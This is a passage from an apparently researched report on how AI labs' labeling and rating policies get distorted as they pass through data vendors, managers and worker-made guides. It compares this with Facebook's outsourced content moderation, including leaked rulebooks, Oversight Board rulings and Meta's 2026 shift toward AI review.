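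GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer and did not respond to the Monitor's request for an interview. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, employs the raters and is responsible for their employment conditions. A limit on questions is an employment condition, but it also affects how well raters understand the rules for Google's product.

### Mercor's experts, 2025 to 2026

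Several Mercor workers described their projects to a magazine reporter who interviewed more than 30 people across the industry. Requests from the unnamed client pass through senior project managers, project managers and team leads, many of them in their twenties.

A former freelance journalist, identified by the pseudonym Katya, worked on several of these projects. She enjoyed the first, which involved writing rubrics, but Mercor paused it two days after she started and then canceled it. A later project was almost identical, except that she also had to find prompts that made the model fail. Mercor paid $8 an hour less for this harder task and allowed no extra time, so she had to decide for herself what to do less carefully.

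Some workers had trouble getting answers even to simple questions. Lindsay, a graphic designer, had been tagging Instagram videos for Meta with about 5,000 others when Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one called Nova, which turned out to be the same job for less money. Nova had no team leads or help channel, so workers asked one another whether they had to repeat the assessments they had already passed. The old instructions may still have been correct, but the workers had nobody to confirm this with.

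Chris, the television producer who asked for guidance and got the picture of a corgi and "Use your judgment", objected that someone who used their judgment and got it wrong would lose the job. Discretion is useful to professionals who know the client's aim and can make an occasional mistake. Those who lack both are safest guessing what the reviewer will accept. Other professionals complained that inexperienced managers gave them contradictory instructions.

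The senior data-company employee who said labs keep vendors in the dark added that vendors "inevitably keep the contributors in the dark". The employee was talking mainly about whether work would continue, because a purchase can fall through after a vendor has trained a thousand people. The remark is good evidence that uncertainty passes down the chain, but weaker evidence that vendors withhold explanations of the rules, since they may not have any themselves.

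Mercor's spokesperson replied that project work can be extended, paused or ended as clients' needs change. She attributed many of the complaints to workers who expected a full-time job. Her reply addresses the complaints about interrupted work better than those about contradictory guidance.

### When the clock overrides the manual

A time target can change a policy without anyone editing the instructions. If a manual requires ten checks and workers have time for only six, each worker has to drop four. They are most likely to drop checks that leave no trace, such as reading a source to the end. The lab does not choose which checks are dropped and will probably never find out.

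Mercor cut one retail expert's time target from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. She had to find prompts about inventory dashboards that a model could not handle, and she eventually asked chatbots for help, which data companies forbid. Another worker, Chris, turned off the monitoring software while he read instructions so that his recorded times would be shorter. If enough people do this, the vendor's records will make it look as if workers need almost no time to learn new rules, and its next estimate of how long a task takes will be even less realistic.

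Workers may not know what target they are expected to meet. In a first-person account of AI training work in The Spinoff, the writer recalls a supervisor named Dana saying that their work was high quality but their speed counted against them. The platform gave a time limit for each task, but workers were not supposed to use all of it. The writer never found out how the company measured speed or what to aim for. Dana explained the instructions as clearly as she could, but in this case an unwritten standard undercut her efforts.

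Workers at more than one vendor reported time pressure. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes Bloomberg interviews with people at Appen and Accenture who were reviewing answers from Google's chatbot Bard at great speed in 2023. A fast pace does not always harm the labels, since a rater who only has to check whether an answer is in the right language may need just a few seconds.

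### Secrecy and the missing purpose

Labs demand secrecy about the task as well as the client's name. Vendors give projects code names that reveal nothing about the work, such as Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst, and divide the work so finely that each worker sees only one part. Dzieza met people deciding whether distorted speech came from a human or a robot, and Victor once spent 36 hours labeling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds without knowing why.

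These measures remove information that workers need. On one of Katya's projects, she rated conversations between a chatbot and people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practicing their English. Her criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. If a user asks about train times in a sentence with two grammatical mistakes, and the chatbot gives the times without mentioning the mistakes, that is a good answer from a general assistant but perhaps a poor one from a language tutor. Her criteria didn't specify which standard to apply, but a rater who knew what the product was for could decide in seconds.

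The damage is easy to overlook in a quality report. Suppose 10 out of 100 conversations depend on this distinction. A rater who judges the other 90 correctly and guesses on those 10 will get about 95 right. The client sees a high score, although the rater was guessing whenever the purpose mattered.

Confidentiality agreements make it harder for workers to share what they know. One Mercor agreement allowed people to describe their work only in broad terms, such as providing expertise in a field to a leading AI lab. Workers who discuss projects in public forums sometimes disguise a project's code name with another, such as "Poe" for Raven, so a colleague who searches for help with Raven will not find the conversation.

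Workers can know who the client is without knowing the purpose of their work. The Texan who rated Sparrow, a project code-named Dolphin, learned that the client was DeepMind by asking the chatbot, but that did not tell her why it should avoid medical advice. Sama's labelers could send questions to OpenAI, but one labeler still had no answer about an ambiguous story. A lab could also explain the purpose without naming itself, for example by writing "this is for a language tutor." That would reveal something about its plans, but much less than a full set of instructions would.

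Some clients may have a good reason to hide a project's purpose from workers. A worker on one of Surge's platforms could rate a chatbot's answers by any criteria she wanted, and she told Dzieza that she did not fully understand what the client was trying to do. If the client wanted her natural preferences, an explanation might have biased them. That reason does not apply to a behavior policy, because the lab wants raters to apply its standard instead of their own.

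### What testimony can establish

Workers are well placed to report what they were told, including whether a manager asked them to slow down or hurry up, whether a question got an answer, and whether a rule changed during a project. Their accounts are most convincing when documents support them, as some do in the Sama case. Fraizer reviewed a recording of the meeting where a GlobalLogic manager told raters which subjects they could discuss.

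Workers usually cannot tell where an instruction came from. When raters were told to "just get the numbers done," the instruction might have come from a Google team that needed a rough measurement quickly, or from a GlobalLogic manager who had promised too much. Only in the second case would it have departed from what the lab wanted.

Sama's workers received different explanations for the end of the OpenAI contracts. At a meeting with human resources, they were told that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content. Four of them said that managers also blamed a TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Sama publicly cited the image project. The workers may have accurately reported what they were told without knowing which reason led to the decision.

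Testimony also doesn't show how common these problems are. People with a grievance have more reason to risk their jobs by talking to a reporter, and several of the GlobalLogic witnesses were involved in a union campaign. Mercor alone has roughly a thousand times as many workers each week as the magazine interviews included. Some workers praised their projects, but mostly for the pay or because the work was interesting, which is little evidence of whether their instructions matched the lab's policy.

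*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, comes closest to a count. It combines a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 interviews. In the survey, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they lacked adequate training for. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

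With a random sample of 160, the margin of error on the 87 percent would be only about five points. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because a union's survey may attract people who are unhappy with their conditions. The question also doesn't measure the loss of policy intent. A rater with too little training could still have an accurate copy of the lab's rules, and a vendor could train raters thoroughly in a rule it got wrong.

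## Guides and forums made by workers

Workers who cannot get an explanation from a vendor often ask each other. They may then apply rules that neither the client nor the vendor has approved, taken from a group chat, a video call or a friend's notes.

### How workers teach each other

Annotators on Remotasks in Nairobi used unofficial WhatsApp groups to tell one another about good tasks. One annotator, Victor, also taught colleagues over Google Meet. When he had worked out a new task, he started a call that anyone could join, and they worked on it together. He told Dzieza that "when on your own, you can't know all the tricks".

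On a live call, a newcomer can point out that Victor's example contradicts the manual. But if nobody from the client or vendor is there, the group learns whether Victor was right only when a reviewer or an automated check accepts or rejects the work. A recorded walk-through could reach more people, but viewers could not interrupt with questions, and it might keep circulating after the client changed the rule.

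Boot camps are more formal. Starting in 2019, Joe, another Nairobi annotator, ran one for Remotasks at four times his previous pay. Every two weeks, 50 recruits came to an office building to learn the work, and more than half usually dropped out. Those who finished went home to work alone. The boot camp was an official channel, but recruits learned the rules from a local trainer. The platform's qualification exams could reveal a trainer's mistake only if they covered the rule he had gotten wrong.

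Some later boot camps were much larger. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has trained recruits for several platforms, told reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) that Kenya alone had more than 100 trainers, each of whom had to have 100 people in boot camps every week. He estimated that about 10% stayed. If five trainers misunderstood a rule, they would teach it wrongly to about 500 recruits that week. Recruits from the same camp would agree with each other, so the vendor would have to compare camps to find the mistake. The high turnover also leaves newcomers with few experienced colleagues to ask.

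A guide can be as simple as a handwritten note. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) describes a worker in Chennai named Anand, who had taped one from his friend Raja to the wall beside his desk. It listed keyboard commands and common searches, and explained how to find the spreadsheets of American states and cities that he needed for some tasks. If one of Raja's tips was wrong, Anand would probably find out only when a client rejected his work.

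Reddit and Discord communities can reach thousands of people at once. The Discord server of Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka, passed 10,000 members in July 2025. Mindrift announces projects there, so its staff could in principle correct a bad answer. In an independent forum, corrections have to come from other workers, who may have worked on an earlier version of the project.

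A group chat can also be the official channel. Chinese AI companies hire Kenyans through WhatsApp groups and without contracts to label video, according to a Rest of World investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*. A worker in such a group might find it hard to tell a supervisor's instruction from a colleague's guess.

### How much workers communicate

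Gray and her colleagues studied four platforms between 2013 and 2015, including Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's UHRS. They interviewed 118 workers in India and collected 1,364 survey responses from India and the United States. In the survey, the researchers asked respondents what they typically did when they did not understand a task's instructions. About 5 percent asked on a forum or blog, and another 5 percent asked a friend or relative who did similar work.

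These figures suggest that most workers did not usually ask one another for help when instructions confused them. However, the question asked only what people typically did, so someone who asked a friend once a month might have chosen another answer. Many of the tasks were also small enough to skip, whereas a rater who has spent hours qualifying for a chatbot project has more reason to find out what an unclear rule means.

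One interviewee, Fareed, a Mechanical Turk worker in Hyderabad, had to verify addresses in places whose street names and postal codes he didn't recognize. He asked his neighbor Zafar how to do the tasks and which clients were known for answering questions about their instructions. Fareed said that clients did not reply immediately and that "asking friends is easier".

Workers also told each other about jobs. In a separate experiment, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers 25 cents to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. In 41.3 percent of the 4,856 responses, workers said they had found it through forums, and in 36.0 percent, by searching Mechanical Turk.

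Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, mapped which Mechanical Turk workers talked to each other. In August and September 2015, they paid workers $1 each to choose a nickname, answer questions and exchange nicknames with workers they knew. Participants could add a link to another person only by entering that person's nickname, which prevented most false links but missed pairs who never exchanged nicknames.

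Of the 10,354 participants, 1,389 (13.4 percent) had at least one link. Half of these had no more than two, while one person had 321. Forums carried 89.9 percent of the links, but many people without links used forums too. In all, 59.1 percent of participants regularly used at least one forum, including more than half of those with no links. A guide posted on a forum could therefore reach many workers who would never speak to its author.

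The study did not measure how often workers explained rules to each other. Participants could report that they talked about tasks, clients, software tools, daily life or other things, but "tasks" could mean either recommending a task or explaining one. Workers with links to other workers had a slightly higher average approval rate, 98.6 percent against 97.4 percent. They may have understood instructions better, chosen easier clients or had more experience. Yin and colleagues warn that they cannot separate cause from effect with their data.

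Workers on Mechanical Turk also rated their clients. Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* (2013) describes a browser extension they built after asking workers what a workers' bill of rights should include. Of the 67 who answered, 35 felt that clients regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. The extension showed reviews next to each client's name. Each review scored the client on communication, pay, fairness and promptness, and had to include a written comment. By 2013 workers had installed the extension more than 7,000 times, and the system received 100,000 page views a month.

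None of the four scores measured whether the instructions were clear, although a reviewer could mention this in the comment. The communication score still helped workers find clients who answered questions. Many clients did not answer them, and one large client told Irani that the time spent reading a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them".

For two years nobody moderated the reviews. Irani and Silberman then recruited moderators from the most prolific reviewers. Any user could flag a review, and a moderator could hide it by adding a second flag. This helped because clients tried to write favorable reviews of themselves. But the moderators were judging whether a review was credible, and they couldn't check advice about a task against the client's internal policy because they had no access to it.

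Turkopticon later became a worker-run advocacy group. Kauffman, who organized for it from 2020, writes that members met with Amazon's Mechanical Turk teams to pass on workers' feedback and propose fixes for problems on the site. Such a group could also combine hundreds of complaints about an unclear rule into one question, which a vendor could answer with less work than hundreds of emails.

### Restoring a rule or replacing it

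A worker-made guide can explain what the official instructions failed to convey. Miceli and Posada's Venezuelan interviewees often received instructions only in English and relied partly on guides made by other workers. A good guide does more than translate the instructions. The worker who kept mislabeling American bathroom fittings had never seen those objects, so a few captioned photographs would have helped her more than a perfect translation.

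Pooling examples can help even when everyone reads the language well. If 30 raters each report one case that a reviewer corrected, they may discover an exception that none of them could have inferred alone. This works best when the reviewer knows the client's policy, because if the reviewer has misread it, the raters will infer the same wrong rule.

In that case the guide replaces the policy with advice on what reviewers accept. In an invented example, a lab wants its chatbot to admit uncertainty when the evidence is unclear and to answer directly when a fact is settled. Raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair includes a warning that it might be wrong. The warning is appropriate in 30 pairs and unnecessary in the other 70. Raters working independently make the right choice 75 percent of the time, so any two agree on 62.5 percent of the pairs.

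But the vendor's reviewer thinks the lab always wants the warning and approves only about 40 of a typical rater's 100 choices. Someone in a WhatsApp group notices the pattern and writes, "Always pick the answer that says it might be wrong." If everyone follows this advice, the results change as follows.

| Measure | Before the guide | After the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the reviewer passes | 40% | 100% |
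| Agreement between two raters | 62.5% | 100% |
| Choices that match the lab's aim | 75% | 30% |
| Majority of five raters matches the lab's aim | 90% | 30% |

The vendor's two usual measures of quality have both improved, but the chatbot now learns from the labels to hedge about settled facts. Before the guide, the lab could have recovered most of its policy by taking a majority vote, because the raters made different mistakes. That no longer works now that they all make the same mistakes. The lab could detect the problem by having its policy team label a small sample and comparing those labels with the raters'.

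The reviewer caused this error, and the guide spread it. Without the guide, raters would probably have learned the same habit from having their work rejected, but more slowly and less uniformly.

On Mechanical Turk, the client decided whether to accept work, so advice on getting approved was at least about the client's decisions. But Irani and Silberman report that some clients gave the same item to several workers and automatically discarded answers that differed from the majority. Under that system, advice becomes correct once enough workers follow it, whatever the client meant.

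It can be hard to tell from a guide's wording whether it will preserve the client's policy or only help workers pass a test. "Label reflections in mirrors" helps a worker pass the Remotasks clothing test and is also what the client wanted. A guide is more likely to preserve the policy if it includes a reason or the limits of the advice, as in "pick the warning when experts disagree". Workers often cannot write that kind of guide because nobody has told them the reason for the policy.

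### Why vendors restrict these channels

Remotasks annotators were repeatedly warned not to discuss their work, even with friends and coworkers. People in the industry told Dzieza that clients demand this secrecy and that leaks are hard to prevent with so many workers. A worker's guide that lists rules and hard cases could reveal what a client's next product does and where its current one fails.

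Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, suggested another motive in the feature *你可能會是下個目標*. He said the labs benefit because workers who cannot describe their experience cannot use it to demand better pay, and he called the silence "their pricing power". Kenya's Data Labelers Association, a workers' group founded in 2025, is campaigning against the strictest confidentiality agreements, according to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*.

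Companies also have reason to stop workers from sharing answers. If five raters copy one person's choice, the client has paid for five judgments and received one. Gray and colleagues, who generally favor collaboration, accept that training data can require independent answers. They propose separating tasks workers may do together from those they must do alone, and explaining to workers why they must do some alone.

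That proposal suggests a compromise for rating work, in which workers could discuss what a rule means but not how to label a live item. This limit would be hard to enforce because the most useful examples usually come from real tasks. A vendor could help by publishing practice items with explanations, so that workers do not need to share live ones. LeadGenius, one of the four platforms in the 2016 study, gave workers a chat tool and paid junior managers for time spent answering questions. But its work was mostly finding business contacts, where answers are usually facts that someone can check.

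Mercor's Nova project had no help channel. Some workers complained on Mercor's subreddit, but the company representatives who moderated it quickly deleted the posts. Workers then set up two unsanctioned subreddits where they could complain freely.

The magazine feature does not give Mercor's reasons for the deletions. The posts it describes were complaints rather than leaked answers, so preventing leaks does not obviously explain why they were deleted. Deleting them also has a drawback for the vendor, because a complaint about contradictory instructions may be the first sign that two managers are teaching different rules. Once discussion moves to an unofficial forum, staff are less likely to see it or correct mistaken replies.

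### What public posts can show

A dated post can show that a rule confused a worker or that certain advice was circulating, but it rarely shows which project the rule belonged to. When Mercor workers call Raven "Poe", outsiders have trouble connecting their posts to a client or a set of instructions. A researcher might count a project twice because it has two nicknames, or merge two projects that share one. Either mistake could make an ordinary difference between projects look like a rule change.

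The people who post are also unrepresentative, because those most worried about their confidentiality agreements stay silent, and moderators may remove what others write. Several subreddits unconnected with Mercor have banned mentions of the company because workers promoted it so aggressively to earn referral bonuses, so a lack of posts there is weak evidence of whether Mercor's instructions are clear.

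Public forums also overrepresent some countries. Among the linked pairs of American workers in Yin and colleagues' study, 91.1 percent communicated through forums, while 76.7 percent of pairs elsewhere at least partly used private channels such as instant messages. For *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, Posada (2022) interviewed 38 Latin American data workers and found that they got support from relatives, neighbors and online groups, mostly through local ties that depended on trust.

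Workers may also object to how outsiders use their posts. *Voices of Workers* (2022), a study of public posts on a crowd workers' forum, found recurring tension between workers and journalists over how the media portrayed the workers. It concluded that the workforce was too varied for any single portrayal and that workers' resistance to publicity made them harder to study.

Reading the instructions themselves can settle questions that posts leave open. Dzieza found that the instructions for one of Victor's Remotasks projects were nearly identical to some that OpenAI used, and concluded that Victor had probably been training ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI's text had passed through Scale AI and reached a worker in Nairobi almost unchanged. The match is not conclusive, because OpenAI had published some of its labeling instructions in 2022 and another client could have copied them. It also does not show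 what Victor told the people who joined his calls.

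## Outsourced social media moderation as a precedent

Social media companies sent written rules through contractors to large workforces years before AI labs did. These workers, called content moderators, decide whether a post stays online. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has the best documented chain, because an employee leaked its rulebooks, moderators described how they used them, and an outside board has published rulings on disputed posts. One of its vendors in Africa was Sama, which later worked for OpenAI.

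### From one page to many layers

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that in about 2009, a dozen Facebook employees moderated the site from a single page of rules. Dave Willner, who worked on that team, recalled that they deleted "things like Hitler and naked people". Most of the moderators were recent graduates, like many of the users, and usually understood what they were looking at, so they could decide cases the page didn't cover.

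Willner then led work on a 15,000-word replacement, which became the basis of Facebook's public Community Standards. The rules were meant to be simple and concrete enough for people without legal training to apply consistently. By 2010 the in-house team could no longer keep up with user reports, and Facebook turned to contractors because they cost less and could hire quickly. By 2020 about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, and most of them worked for vendors such as Accenture, Cognizant and Genpact.

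For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant's site in Phoenix. Besides Facebook's public standards, moderators there had longer internal guidelines and a 15,000-word document called "Known Questions", which Facebook later merged into the guidelines. Official changes usually arrived every other Wednesday. Smaller clarifications came almost daily, often as posts on Workplace, Facebook's social network for businesses. Slide decks covered special topics.

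A change in January 2019 helps explain why the text kept growing. Moderators had always removed "I hate all men" as an attack on a gender. Facebook then told them to consider whether the writer had just been through a breakup, in which case the sentence could stay. Few moderators would have made the same exception without an instruction.

### One rule on its way to the moderators

In December 2018, The New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of Facebook's internal moderation documents in *Inside Facebook's Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*. Several dozen Facebook employees met every other Tuesday to settle the rules. Moderators received the rules in dozens of PowerPoint presentations and Excel spreadsheets written by different parts of the company, with no master file combining them.

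The rule on hate groups shows how a decision could fail to reach some of these files. Facebook kept an internal list of banned groups, and moderators had to remove any post that praised, supported or represented one of them. In April 2018 the company designated Ma Ba Tha, an extremist group in Myanmar, as a hate organization, but an instruction to leave up posts supporting the group remained in the moderators' slides on hate speech in the country. Activists found that such posts were still widespread months later, and Facebook corrected the slides only after the newspaper asked about them.

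In its reply, Facebook (2018) admitted to "one outdated training deck in circulation" but said it had begun removing support for Ma Ba Tha in April, through its own sweeps and in response to user reports. Both accounts could be accurate, because the sweeps could have caught many posts while moderators with the old slides approved others. Neither the newspaper nor the company said how many moderators had used the old deck.

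The instruction was out of date, since it had matched the policy until April. The problem also began inside Facebook, so a vendor that taught the deck perfectly would still have taught the wrong rule.

The leaked files contained other kinds of loss too. According to one slide, any post that degraded an entire religion broke Indian law. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun told the newspaper that the law bans blasphemy only under certain conditions, such as an intent to inflame violence. The slide left out these conditions, which made the rule much broader. The file on the Balkans, which Facebook had last updated in 2016, still listed the war criminal Ratko Mladic as a fugitive, although police had arrested him in 2011. Another slide called Mladic "Rodney Young", apparently because its writers expected readers to use Google Translate.

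Moderators in Indonesia received an instruction to remove appeals for volcano victims because one co-sponsor was on the list of banned groups. The list may have been accurate, but the rule had no exception for disaster relief, so even perfect copying would have produced the same result.

Facebook said the files were only for training, but moderators told the newspaper that they consulted the files every day. The files were therefore their working policy, regardless of what was in the public standards.

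### Rules that contractors made

Vendors made some of the rules themselves. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. The managers then had to fill gaps in the standards. Three former moderators recalled that the standards did not mention images of erotic choking, so a team leader allowed them unless the fingers visibly pressed into the skin, a rule Facebook may not have known about.

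One moderator told The New York Times that one office approved any post nobody there could read. Facebook said this would violate its rules, which include arrangements for unfamiliar languages. Justin Osofsky, the vice president who oversaw the contracts, blamed any such shortcuts on middle managers at the vendors. If he was right, the vendor had replaced a rule about finding a qualified reader with one that got through posts faster.

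Vendors' managers and Facebook's staff could also contradict each other, or themselves. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, managers posted instructions on Workplace to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Workplace ranked posts by how much attention they attracted instead of by date. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

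More of the documented errors come from Facebook than from its vendors, but that may be because of which evidence is available. The leaker worked for Facebook and had access to its files. When a team leader at a vendor makes a ruling out loud, there is no written record, so it becomes public only if someone remembers it and tells a reporter.

### The company's case and the error figures

Facebook defended its system mainly by pointing to its size. In 2018 it had reviewers at more than 20 sites, covering over 50 languages around the clock. Such a staff would be hard to build without contractors. Facebook also said that outside experts contributed to its policy meetings, that it had published its internal enforcement guidelines, and that reviewers had no quotas. Silver (2018) wrote in *Hard Questions* that the policy team drew on specialists in subjects such as counterterrorism and child exploitation.

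Moderators disputed the part about speed. They told The New York Times that they felt pressure to review about a thousand items a day and had eight to ten seconds for each post, and longer for videos. Newton found no formal quota in Phoenix, but managers there asked for an explanation if a moderator's daily count fell into the 200s.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in November 2018 that moderators got more than one case in ten wrong. Barrett calculated that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day if moderators reviewed all three million items that users and software flagged each day. The total would be smaller if software settled some of them alone. Monika Bickert, who ran Facebook's policy team, pointed out that even 99 percent accuracy would leave a lot of mistakes, which would be 30,000 a day on Barrett's figures.

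Barrett's report also includes a higher error rate, but it is a poor measure of ordinary decisions because it comes from a search for mistakes. The news organization ProPublica collected more than 900 posts that readers thought Facebook had handled wrongly and asked the company about 49 of them. Facebook admitted mistakes on 22, or 45 percent.

Barrett argued that outsourcing had made moderation worse. Facebook had expanded into countries such as Myanmar without enough moderators who knew the languages, and disputes between moderators and quality reviewers took up time at the vendors' offices. He recommended that Facebook employ its moderators directly and double their number. His evidence that the vendors' offices were chaotic is good, but he had no in-house moderators doing the same work to compare with, so he could not measure how many errors outsourcing caused. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter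 all refused to let him visit a moderation site.

### How a high accuracy score can miss the policy

Facebook audited its vendors more closely than many AI data projects seem to audit theirs. In Phoenix, a moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, and a quality reviewer at Cognizant checked 50 or 60 of them. Facebook's own employees then checked some of the reviewer's decisions. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error. The target was 95 percent agreement, and the site was at about 92 percent when Newton wrote. Cognizant's Tampa site had a target of 98 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

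A moderator in Phoenix, whom Newton calls Miguel, thought little of the score. He said Cognizant would get credit for a correct decision if he and the auditor both approved an obvious sale of heroin.

Auditors who use the same guidance as the moderators will repeat its mistakes, and a data vendor's accuracy score has the same problem. Suppose moderators review 1,000 posts, deciding whether to keep or remove each one, and the internal guidance contradicts the public policy on 100 of them. Those 100 might all be posts praising a group that the slides still list as permitted.

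| Decisions that match the internal guidance | Audit score | Match the public policy, all 1,000 posts | Match the public policy, the 100 affected posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 5% |
| 99% | 99% | 89.2% | 1% |

Better training raises the score and improves decisions on the other 900 posts. On the affected posts, it removes the last few correct decisions, which moderators had made by misapplying the guidance.

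Individual scores were also noisy. With 55 audited decisions, a moderator could make at most two errors and stay above 95 percent. Someone whose true accuracy was exactly 95 percent would miss the target in about half of all weeks by chance. A score below the target put a moderator's job at risk, so moderators had good reason to appeal every lost point.

In 2022 the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation, ruled on a case from Croatia about a cartoon that showed ethnic Serbs as rats. The rulebook leaked in 2018 had included a list of forbidden dehumanizing comparisons, such as comparing Jews to rats. Yet the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* reports that about 40 moderators left the cartoon up before Meta removed it as hate speech. So many wrong decisions about one post suggest a shared cause. The Board recommended telling reviewers that the ban also covers implicit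 references to a group, if people would reasonably understand them. An auditor without that guidance could also have judged all of the moderators' decisions correct.

### English rules for posts in other languages

The Oversight Board can read Meta's confidential guidance, so it can compare the public rule with the internal one. In *Myanmar bot* (2021), the Board examined a Burmese post from two months after the military coup. The writer suggested ways to cut off the army's money and, in passing, swore at China over its policy in Hong Kong. Four members of Facebook's Burmese review team agreed that this was hate speech against Chinese people.

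The public rule protected people, not countries. The Board's two translators had no doubt that the writer meant the Chinese state. Facebook then explained that, under an unpublished default, moderators had to assume that a swear word combined with "Chinese" referred to the people as well as the country, unless writers made clear that they meant only the country. In Burmese, a single word covers both, so a default that may work tolerably in English catches a good deal of ordinary criticism of a government.

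The Board thought the rest of the post made the meaning clear, so the reviewers may also have misapplied the default. It recommended that Facebook provide its internal standards in the languages its moderators work in, starting where the risks to human rights were greatest. Facebook declined in September 2021, saying that all its moderators were fluent in English.

The same disagreement arose again in 2022 over Arabic. An Instagram user had posted insults for effeminate men in order to reclaim the words. Meta removed the post and restored it after further reviews. The Oversight Board asked Meta to translate its internal standards and Known Questions into Modern Standard Arabic because it thought this would help moderators recognize permitted uses of slurs.

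Meta refused again and gave fuller reasons in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*. It argued that its guidance changes so fast that translations would lag behind and might convey the rules unreliably, while a single English text keeps enforcement consistent worldwide. Meta supplements this text with slur lists for each region. Regional teams must collect at least 50 examples of a word in use before the policy team considers it, and vendors can propose additions. The lists let regional teams and vendors pass local knowledge up the chain, which is rare in the data projects that workers have described.

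Meta's worry about lag is reasonable, given the state of its Balkans file. But when the guidance is in English, each moderator has to translate it, matching English definitions to Burmese or Arabic words within seconds and without anyone checking the result. Translating the Burmese guidance would not have removed the default, but a translator would probably have noticed that the rule depended on a distinction Burmese does not make in a single word. Meta could limit the lag by translating the stable parts of its standards and keeping the daily updates in English.

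Later cases revealed other differences between the public and internal rules. In a 2025 decision on posts about migrants, the Oversight Board objected to an internal presumption that an attack refers only to a minority of a group unless the post states otherwise. A reader of the public rule would expect an attack on "migrants" to count as an attack on migrants in general. In another Oversight Board case, *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, moderators had assessed only one image from a poem spread over several, and that image contained slurs. The software had not shown them the other images, a problem that better written rules would not have fixed.

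The Oversight Board has had some success in getting Meta's public rules to match its guidance to reviewers. Meta changed the public wording of its policy on violent images to match that guidance, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. Users can now see which rule moderators apply, but the change doesn't show whether that rule is the one the policy's writers originally intended.

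### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) reviewed how the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Its 2022 report draws on internal data, individual cases and interviews with Meta's staff and affected users.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often failed to remove Hebrew posts that broke the rules. Meta had a classifier, a program that flags likely violations, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR found no sign of intentional bias. The same written policy had different effects because Meta's enforcement tools and staffing differed by language.

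The review suggested two causes for the wrong removals in Arabic. Meta may have sent posts to moderators who didn't know the dialect, and its Arabic classifiers may have made more errors with Palestinian Arabic. According to the review, the second problem was likely, because human reviewers had supplied the training data and the classifiers would have learned the mistakes of those who misunderstood the dialect. A reward model can learn raters' misreadings in the same way.

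An outsourced worker for Meta mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a block list while copying terms from an updated version of the US Treasury's list of sanctioned organizations. The Treasury list included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and the worker shortened the name. The block hid the hashtag from search results when people were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered during prayers days earlier. Nobody who knew the name's other meaning checked the addition. BSR blamed a lack of oversight at Meta and recommended that the company's own staff approve such additions.

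BSR's figures cannot show what the right removal rates would have been, because nobody knows how many posts in each language broke the rules. The internal data was also not good enough to publish in detail. Meta pointed out in its response, *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, that BSR had praised the company's crisis center, whose staff included native speakers of both languages.

By June 2025, Meta had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, according to its final update (Meta, 2025). Four of these were already complete when it first responded in September 2022. Meta was still working on one more and had decided to do nothing further on the remaining four. In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it launched a system for sending Arabic posts to moderators who know the dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update contains no measurements.

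### From vendors to AI review

Some vendors have since left the business. Cognizant announced in 2019 that it would stop moderating content for Facebook because the work no longer fitted its strategy. Barrett later argued in Just Security that such departures were another reason for platforms to bring moderation in-house. Meta has instead moved much of the work to AI.

Meta changed its policies and enforcement in January 2025, and in March 2026 it announced "more advanced AI systems" for moderation, according to a Guardian report quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that humans used to handle, according to the Financial Times, as summarized in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which adds that people usually still handle appeals. Meta planned to cut human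 review of some types of content by more than 90 percent before the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) makes clear that this figure refers to the workload for those types. The title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) wrongly suggests that it refers to reviewers.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and found 10 percent more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

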